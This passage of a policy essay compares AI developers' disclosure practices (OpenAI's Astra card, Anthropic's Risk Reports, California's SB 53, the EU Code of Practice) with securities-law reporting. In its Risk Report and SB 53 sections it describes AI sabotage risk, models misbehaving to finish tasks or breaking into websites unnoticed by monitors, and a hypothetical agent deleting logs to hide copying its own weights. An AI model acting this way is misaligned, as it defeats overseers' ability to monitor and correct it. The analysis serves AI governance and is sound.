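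A better rule would be based on the effect of a change. Suppose a developer must update its card whenever a single change raises a model's rate of dangerous answers by more than 5 percentage points. Four changes that each add 2 points would raise the rate by 8 points without requiring an update. If the rise is instead measured from the last published card, the third change brings it to 6 points and an update is due. Securities law similarly requires a company selling from a shelf registration to update it for changes that are fundamental "individually or in the aggregate".

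Such a rule needs tests that the developer can rerun cheaply, and it will miss harms that nobody thought to measure, as GPT-4o's sycophancy showed. A short public list of changes to instructions, tools and safeguards could supplement the rule by letting outsiders look for problems the developer's tests did not cover.

Developers already revise their cards voluntarily. By 29 September, OpenAI had made six entries in the Astra card's change log, including one for dots, a new product consisting of always-on agents that run on Astra. On 9 September, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card's summary now includes a sentence on the limits of those tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary from launch day, reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but does not include that sentence.

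On 22 September OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. The wrong scores had stood for 19 days. A clinic that had chosen the model partly because of those scores would have had to go back to the change log to learn that they were wrong.

Anthropic's change logs contain corrections too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally misstated which part of a reasoning benchmark the company had used in training. Anthropic updated its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February to link to a separate report on sabotage risk, which it published that day, at least four days after the card.

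These revisions make the cards more accurate, and a dated log is far better than a silent edit. But nobody sets a deadline for revisions, and readers have little reason to reopen a card they have already read. A duty to correct a card within a few days and notify customers directly would mostly solve both problems without requiring a full new card.

### Danger before release

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Many safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model shortly before its release. METR pointed out that a powerful model can cause harm as soon as it exists, before such tests can prevent it. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model itself can take harmful actions while it works inside the company.

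METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, during training, and ideally to forecast them before training begins. It also wanted developers to improve their security and internal monitoring, and to be more open about what their unreleased models can do.

A report on a model used only inside the company can reasonably be shorter or partly confidential. A company has far fewer employees than a public model has users, and it can monitor them more closely. Publishing the abilities of an unreleased model could also help competitors and attract thieves. But internal use still carries risk, because a developer's own staff often work with fewer restrictions than customers do, and an internal model may have access to the company's code and to the systems that train its successors.

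In its treatment of Astra, OpenAI now largely accepts METR's premise. Its framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model with Astra's abilities. The company encrypted Astra's weights, monitored all work in which it used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also restricted access at first, then made Astra more widely available as a coding assistant.

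OpenAI published this account on 3 September, after the internal use it describes. In the card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI does not say when that use began, so readers cannot calculate the delay. They would have learned even less if OpenAI had kept Astra for internal use only.

A developer can still choose to publish a system card for a model that it holds back. In April 2026, Anthropic issued one for Claude Mythos Preview while announcing that it would not make the model generally available. Outsiders knew to look for that card because Anthropic had announced the model. But when a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders have no date from which to measure a delay in disclosure. A report due on a fixed schedule, such as Anthropic's Risk Report, avoids that problem if it covers internal models.

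## Anthropic's Risk Reports: periodic disclosure by a developer

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The reports cover only catastrophic risks, but they include some models that Anthropic never releases. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic decides what the reports must cover, how often they appear and when an outsider must check them.

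### From pausing to reporting

The policy originally relied less on disclosure. Its first version, from 2023, set out capability levels and the protections a model needed at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. It still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, for example if it has an extremely capable model, a clear lead over competitors and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

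A company's judgment that the benefits justify the risks is harder for outsiders to check than a promise to pause at a set level, which is fairly definite. Outsiders therefore depend more on the evidence the company publishes with that judgment.

Until October 2024, Anthropic aimed to evaluate its models thoroughly every three months, which is the shorter end of the three-to-six-month interval for its Risk Reports. It finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026) and then moved to six months. The company had found that the three-month schedule led its staff to favour frequent tests over better ones.

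Anthropic published five editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and August 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a report describes the company's models and actions as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. With reports every six months, new developments would go unreported for 121 days on average and 212 at most, slightly less than under the SEC's half-yearly proposal.

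### Which models a report covers

A Risk Report covers every model that is publicly available on the coverage date, but only some internal ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to include an internal model if it judged that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares internal models with those in a previous Risk Report, and considers only the risks from misaligned models (roughly, models that act against their developer's intentions) and from automated research. Under both versions, the reports always include internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

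The new comparison could let Anthropic leave significant models out of its reports. Suppose an August report covers an internal model that is much riskier than anything on sale, and in September Anthropic starts using a second internal model that is about as risky as the first. Version 3.0 would require the next report to cover the second model. Version 3.4 would let Anthropic omit it, unless it did autonomous research on a large scale. This avoids repetition, but the public might never learn that the second model existed.

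Anthropic must also publish some analyses between reports. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. As under the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, the company could postpone the deadline by putting off this determination, and Anthropic's policy does not forbid unreasonable delay.

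Under these terms, the invented developer's next report would have to cover the filter it loosened in May, because reports must include noteworthy changes to safeguards. The July internal model would need an analysis within 30 days, but only if the developer decided it was significantly riskier than earlier models. The June discovery that a public model could break into well-defended networks might not appear, because cybersecurity is not one of the policy's main categories of risk and is covered only where it contributes to one of them.

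### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses that threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

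In Anthropic's example of the doubling, more computing power and better methods together make AI training nine times as effective in a year. Two years at that pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so doubling the speed means reaching 81 times in one year. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if automation only kept progress at its old pace while other sources of progress slowed down. Its models could then be doing a large share of the research without an outside review becoming compulsory.

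Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review of a report by redacting little of it, whereas a listed company must be audited even if it publishes its accounts in full. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy give final approval to each report.

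### The first report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February rated four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | What could happen | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power or bring on other dangers | Very low |
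| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain one | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Better-resourced groups create one that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. In evaluations, it could do long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was far from able to fully automate research. For existing kinds of weapons, the report also covered Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model with lighter protections.

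Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and continuing it kept the company in a position to do useful things. A 10-K contains no such judgment, since a listed company does not have to show investors that its activities benefit society. The judgment is useful because it commits Anthropic to a position that others can dispute. But the benefits Anthropic weighed depend on its own survival, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

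The ratings are also hard to compare because they are words rather than numbers. One of the few figures concerns sabotage, where Anthropic gave priority to cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2 percent to at least 3 percent. This threshold indicates how serious the outcome would be, but not what probability "very low" means.

METR, an AI testing nonprofit, reviewed the report's section on automated research, with access to some material that Anthropic had not made public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk, though the risk itself could still have been very low.

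METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May. One assessed the section as METR first received it, and the other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommended the original version to readers.

The policy had not required this review, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model was highly capable. For about ten weeks, readers had a "very low" rating but no published outside assessment of the argument for it. An auditor's opinion comes with the annual accounts, which is much more useful to anyone who has to act on them than an opinion that arrives weeks later.

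### One risk from February to August

The risk of sabotage has the longest record. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. The assessment was practice for future obligations, and both Anthropic staff and METR reviewed it.

The February report gave Opus 4.6 the same rating. Anthropic argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect consistent dangerous goals, and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model could not have undermined those tests and had little ability to carry out complex plans without revealing its reasoning. Anthropic then considered eight ways sabotage might happen, such as a model planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the data used to train its successors.

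In April, Anthropic published a report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned release, but also significantly more capable than any earlier one. Staff were letting it work with more autonomy, and it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. If Anthropic had published only company-wide reports, with no updates between them, its February analysis of Opus 4.6 would have stood until August.

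Anthropic published its second company-wide report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, its new name for the sabotage category, from very low to low. The eight ways in which sabotage might happen were familiar, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but the report had a more formal argument. It divided misalignment into faults that Anthropic knows about, unknown faults that would show up in a wide range of situations, and unknown faults that would show up only in particular ones. The total risk is the sum of the results for these three groups:

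risk = probability of the fault × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For example, suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and safeguards would prevent 90 percent of the harm. The risk is then 2 percent of the remaining 10 percent, or 0.2 percent of the full harm. If safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the risk is 1 percent, five times as high.

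thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The claims he quotes from the report are verbal, such as that an unknown, widespread fault is "very unlikely". Outsiders can see which assumptions matter, but can't recalculate the result with different ones.

According to a news article carried by Webull, Anthropic believed that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". It chose the more cautious rating partly because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, not because the values in the formula had changed. It had also seen models misbehave to finish difficult tasks, although it still thought these known faults were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

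Raising the rating was sensible, but readers can't tell from a one-word rating how much of the increase reflects greater risk and how much reflects lower confidence. Anthropic's models had become much stronger since February, and its confidence in its own evidence had fallen. Separate ratings for risk and confidence would have been clearer, and Anthropic had come close to publishing them in February for new kinds of weapon.

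thezvi also disputes Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The company had not noticed models breaking into real websites during its own evaluations until it searched its records after events at OpenAI. If monitoring missed this, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent may be higher than Anthropic assumed. A one-step rise in the rating may not be enough to allow for that.

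### A gap in the weapons filters

Press coverage of the August report focused on the misalignment rating. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered a disclosure about biological weapons more serious. It reported that the classifiers that block help with making such weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with this protection, until April 2026.

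The contractors were providing human feedback for training, and Anthropic could presumably identify them more easily than members of the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than leaving the public service unprotected for eleven months. But the gap existed when Anthropic published its February report. Its summary lists real-time classifiers among the current protections and mentions exemptions only for users Anthropic had vetted.

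A company-wide report is a suitable place to disclose a gap like this one. The gap affected a whole stream of work and several models over nearly a year, so no single system card was the obvious place for it. But if the August report was the first public account, readers learned of the gap 106 to 135 days after it closed, depending on which day in April that was. An event notice could have corrected the February report much sooner.

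### The August report beside the June system card

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, about two months before its second company-wide report. The documents overlap but serve different readers.

| Subject | June system card | August Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | Mythos 5, the most capable model that Anthropic had trained | Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 |
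| Main evidence | Results on a wide range of tasks, from coding to life sciences | Evidence on three categories of catastrophic risk |
| Events after launch | Too late for a launch-day card | A fault that weakened one of Fable 5's safeguards for a few days |
| Main conclusion | What the new models can do and how they behave | How much risk Anthropic's activities pose overall |

The most important difference is Model 2, which the June card does not mention and Anthropic does not plan to release. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capability, it was only about a month of normal progress ahead of Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work.

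Other facts appear in the Risk Report because they arose after launch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, describes how Anthropic tries to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's outputs. One defence rewrites the notes that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task so they reveal less of its reasoning. A bug limited this defence on one service for a few days after the launch. Anthropic also acknowledged that its defences against this copying were "not yet highly robust".

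The card is more useful to anyone choosing a model. In it, Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 on most tasks, but about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where its safety classifiers intervene. A laboratory that wants help with biology needs to know this before paying for the model. The card also covers matters unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as the new model's stronger preference for creative tasks.

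Most of the repetition between Anthropic's Risk Reports and its system cards is in the evidence about dangerous abilities. In February, Anthropic wrote that the sections on capabilities in its Risk Report often drew heavily on its system cards. The cards also assess some of the same risks. According to a reader's summary, *Section 2*, about 30 pages of the Mythos Preview card covered Anthropic's assessment of weapons and autonomy risks. Anthropic could shorten its Risk Reports by citing those results and use the space to explain how the risks from several models combine.

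The report does not always cover the newest model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the August report's coverage date but before the report was published. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes part of this timeline. Anthropic had introduced the coverage date only 37 days before publication. Under version 3.0, the report would have had to cover every model public on the day it was published.

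Anthropic wanted to avoid rewriting a long report at short notice, and annual accounts, like the report, describe a company as of an earlier date. The Opus 5 card supplied much of the information the report lacked, but a user still had to read both documents to learn how the model performed and how well Anthropic was managing risk.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the wider case for rules of this kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply the rules to developers that meet a criterion such as spending a very large amount on AI research. Many other proposals apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

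They argue that the danger depends on the developer's behavior as well as each model's properties. A developer decides who can access the weights, how closely to monitor its models and how much research to hand over to them. These choices affect all of its models. A threshold based on training may also become outdated as developers find other ways to improve models, and a developer can make a model more dangerous after training by giving it new tools.

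The August report supports much of this argument. The missing classifiers were a failure in the company's operations, and no rule that depended on a release would have covered Model 2. thezvi also lists sections of the report about training that mistakenly rewarded misbehaviour and about a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders need to know how the developer works to assess such problems.

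But company-wide reports can obscure facts about individual models. Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models together, and the February report gave one rating for existing kinds of weapon across Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4, which had different abilities and protections. Suppose a developer has ten equally popular models, nine of which give dangerous answers to 1 percent of test questions and one to 20 percent. The average of 2.9 percent looks tolerable but describes none of the models, so customers of the tenth need a separate figure for it.

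This objection concerns what a report should contain more than whom the law should regulate. A law could apply to developers above a certain size and still require a card for every model they release. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports adding company-wide duties, particularly for internal models, more than it supports dropping duties tied to particular models.

### A company that sets its own terms

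Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February and August reports, and some of the revisions changed what the ratings meant. In February, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to models that could significantly help threat actors make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to models that could substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

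The new threshold is wider in that it includes weapons only as harmful as COVID-19, but it covers fewer of the ways a model might help, and thezvi worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon. More broadly, he complains that developers tend to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need to be loosened, but wants a higher bar for changing them, especially when a decision is pending.

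Anthropic describes the policy as a "living document" and publishes its reasons for each revision. It explained that an early definition of doubled AI progress was ambiguous because readers could take it to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Fixing an unclear rule is better than keeping it for consistency. The board must approve each change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

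Even so, a clear change log does not make ratings under different thresholds comparable. When a listed company changes an accounting method, it generally has to recalculate earlier figures so that investors can compare them. Anthropic could similarly state its rating under both the old and the new threshold in the first report after a change. It could then improve its definitions, and readers could still tell whether a different rating reflected a change in risk or in the definition.

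Anthropic also remains its own main reviewer. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised feedback on each report from "separate internal reviewers", but version 3.4 requires only that the company seek comprehensive internal feedback. According to thezvi, the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review as of the August report, and he thinks it should do so next time. That report included a review by Claude, which raised a concern that training might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable. The concern may be valid, but a review by the developer's own model is not independent.

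Anthropic answers in its policy that no organisations or procedures are yet well established for this kind of review, and calls its approach an experiment. It requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish criticism, apart from confidential details. It also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. METR's review shows that outsiders can already assess at least one section, so the shortage of reviewers is a better reason to start with a few sections than to wait until a model crosses the threshold.

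Despite his objections, thezvi came to see value in periodic reports, which he had initially doubted. He found that almost all of the 186-page August report was new and that it disclosed mistakes Anthropic could have kept to itself. This openness will last only as long as Anthropic is willing to continue it, and an embarrassing report gives the company a reason to disclose less next time.

Other developers publish some of the same information in different forms. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a safety update that also discussed its safeguards, but the update was tied to that launch and did not commit the company to a regular schedule. California requires reports every three months from Anthropic and other large developers, but these go to the state.

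## California, New York and EU rules that combine release, periodic and incident reports

Anthropic could stop publishing its Risk Reports, but it must comply with California's SB 53. The law requires reports at release, at regular intervals and after serious incidents, though the public sees only some of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

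### What developers must publish in California

Under *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases one. The 1964 securities amendments similarly required reports from companies that had never made a registered offering. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

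Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They can put this in a system card.

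The report comes out at the same point as a prospectus, but the law requires much less of it. OpenAI could have left out most of what made the GPT-6 Astra card useful to customers, such as the rate of unauthorised transactions in office tasks, because it was not about catastrophic risk. The developer also designs the assessments it summarises, and no agency reviews the report before launch.

A developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

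"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party. It does not include internal use, or giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. The hypothetical developer would therefore not need a transparency report for the model it started using internally in July.

Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks. These must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of internal use. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

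That deadline is generous. If a developer raises the threshold for extra safeguards on 1 March and releases a model on 10 March, it has until 31 March to publish the new framework, so readers could be judging the model against an outdated threshold for three weeks. The closest equivalent in securities law is a listed company's amendment to its code of ethics, which the company generally must disclose within four business days. Anthropic already publishes changes to its framework by the day they take effect, so a shorter deadline seems practical.

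### Summaries of the risk from internal use

SB 53 also covers models available only inside the company. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. These summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

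The default interval is the same as for a 10-Q, but the developer has far more freedom than a listed company would have even under the SEC's 2026 proposal. California's law does not define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the alternative schedule.

The duty also applies only to assessments the developer has made. The developer must make some, because its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and the law requires it to follow that framework. But it has considerable control over when and how thoroughly it assesses those risks. By contrast, a 10-Q must contain a full set of quarterly accounts, whether or not management would have prepared them otherwise.

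If the hypothetical developer had sent its last summary on 1 July, the next would be due on 1 October, 87 days after it began using its stronger internal model. On a half-yearly schedule, the state might not learn of the model until 1 January, 179 days after that use began. Either summary would cover the model only if the developer had assessed it by then. This is still an improvement on system cards, which would never cover it.

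### What counts as a critical safety incident

Reports of critical safety incidents also go to the Office of Emergency Services. Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm.

One part of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies the weights and sells them to a hostile government, the developer does not have to report the theft under this part unless someone is hurt. The law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that also includes a theft that causes property damage, but it doesn't control what developers must report.

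Another part covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which depends on a separate definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
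- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

On the most natural reading, a cyberattack that a model carries out alone is reportable under this part if it causes $1.2 billion of damage but not if it causes $300 million. An attack by a criminal who closely directs the model probably isn't reportable, however much damage it causes, unless the model also evades someone's control.

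SB 53 excludes falls in the value of shares from property damage. If a failure cut a developer's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. Under the *Basic* test, by contrast, an event is material because of its effect on shareholders. California's definition counts harm to everybody else, which suits AI better, but the threshold is so high that a disaster for one hospital could fall below it.

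A third part is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough here. But the law does not define loss of control, and a developer might argue that a model that misunderstood its instructions was never out of control.

Only the remaining part can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that deletes its activity logs to hide an attempt to copy its own weights would probably qualify, but one that openly ignores an order to stay off the internet probably would not, because it uses no deception.

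The definition excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible because otherwise the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report, and some might stop looking.

SB 53's four-part definition of a critical safety incident would not cover the hypothetical developer's discovery in June that its public model could break into well-defended networks, because the model had harmed and deceived nobody. The law therefore doesn't require an incident report for this kind of dangerous finding, although such a finding can matter more to the public than a minor accident.

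The law also has no regular process for closing that gap. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to learn of its weaknesses some other way.

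A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office.

Starting the 15 days at discovery may not solve the problem with Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, where the clock starts only when the company decides that a cyberattack is material. A developer could say that it had discovered odd behaviour but was still working out whether this was a critical safety incident. The argument would be most plausible for deception, where the developer has to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. The law allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more but, unlike Item 1.05, does not require it to.

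### Why California keeps some reports confidential

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. The Legislature explained in the law that publishing them could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident".

There are good reasons to withhold some details. A report on a live attack could show the attacker what the developer knows, and an internal-use summary might describe weaknesses in the systems that protect the weights. Developers may also write more frankly if competitors and opposing lawyers will not see the reports.

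The reason is weaker for the main conclusions of an internal-use assessment. Anthropic disclosed its internal Model 2 and its ratings of the overall risk in the August Risk Report. California could similarly require a developer to disclose briefly to the public that it is using a more capable model internally and how serious it thinks the risk is, while keeping the technical details secret.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but does not require it to review their internal-use summaries. Under the codified text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the office must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The provision that lets the office pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies does not mention the summaries. A developer could therefore send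 an alarming summary on time with no legal guarantee that an expert would read it.

In this respect, the summaries are more like the confidential notices that US banks send their regulators than like a 10-Q. But bank supervisors can also inspect banks and order changes, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable powers.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover internal use. The Attorney General will produce a separate yearly report on disclosures by whistleblowers.

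SB 53 does not specify what the incident report must contain beyond this. Readers might learn the number and rough types of incidents, but probably not which models were involved. So few companies train frontier models that the office may struggle to describe even two or three incidents without identifying the developer. If the office receives no reports, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened or the serious events fell outside the definition.

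The yearly schedule is also too slow to protect users. If the office reviews an incident in February 2027, the incident could first appear in the January 2028 report, 11 months later. An 8-K names the company and is public as soon as the company files it, so investors can act on it. California's yearly summary may help legislators decide whether to change the law, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to switch off a particular model.

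### The EU's Model Report

The European Union also combines the three kinds of report, but it relies more on the release document after release. Its AI Act sets general duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned those duties into detailed safety and security commitments for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

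Signing the Code is voluntary. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting duties discussed here. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign, and it was still not on the list a year later.

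Signing the Code of Practice makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, but does not prove that it does. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

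Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report describes the model, the developer's tests and safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored.

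The developer must also explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed and how it decided to go ahead. The Astra card was least informative on this subject. The Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

This list adds something useful that securities law lacks. The SEC must write one list of 8-K events for thousands of companies, but an AI developer can identify the facts its own safety case depends on. In March the invented developer could have written that its justification assumed the model could not break into a well-defended network without expert help. When that assumption failed in June, the developer would have struggled to claim that the discovery was unimportant. A developer could still write very narrow conditions, and the AI Office would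 need to challenge them.

The AI Office gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risks. For a release on 10 March 2026, this would move the deadline to 31 March. The model can be in use during that time, so there is no waiting period like the SEC's review of a first offering.

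### When the Model Report needs an update

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives several examples, including:

- a change in the model's abilities or behaviour, such as from further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers
- a change in how people use the model or connect it to other systems
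- a serious incident or near miss involving that model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

A near miss is a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Because near misses are included, a developer may have to reconsider its own model after a competitor narrowly avoids an accident. SB 53 has no comparable provision.

If a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and report before making the change available. For other triggers, it must finish them within a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. The developer has five business days after approving the update to give it to the AI Office.

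In the invented case, if the developer's justification depended materially on its filter, it would have had to finish an update before loosening the filter on 12 May. The discovery of 9 June would clearly require an update. If the developer approved the new report on Tuesday 30 June, the AI Office would have to receive it by 7 July. The Code's rule for outdated safety reports is therefore much like the securities-law rule for accounts that investors should no longer rely on, but it lacks the fixed four-day deadline and the public notice.

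The internal model of 6 July would not get its own Model Report, because the developer never put it on the market. The AI Office might still know something about it from the March model's report, which had to describe, in general terms, how the developer expected to develop that model over the next six months and how its more advanced models might differ. That description resembles the discussion of known trends in a 10-K or 10-Q, though it would be much less precise than a report on the internal model.

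The Code also requires signatories to update the Model Report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A signatory can skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as an approved reference model.

A developer that releases better models every few months may rarely have to make a six-month update, because each model could stop being among its most capable before the update is due. Customers often keep using older models, and for them the event triggers matter more than the periodic update.

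The Model Report is the nearest AI equivalent of a prospectus that later filings keep current. Signatories can refer to information already in other reports to the AI Office, just as a listed company can incorporate its 10-K by reference. The main difference is again the audience, since a prospectus is for investors, while the public gets only a summary of the Model Report. The Code requires that summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards if published.

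### Deadlines for serious incidents in the EU

The EU Code's incident deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Each runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The last column compares these events with California's definition.

| Serious incident under the EU Code | First report due | Would SB 53 require a report? |
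|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if the event fits one of its four categories; disruption alone is not enough |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Not for a theft of weights alone, if nobody is hurt |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes, if it results from unauthorised access to weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk |
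| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | Bodily injury can count in the same ways; other harm usually has to result from a catastrophic risk |

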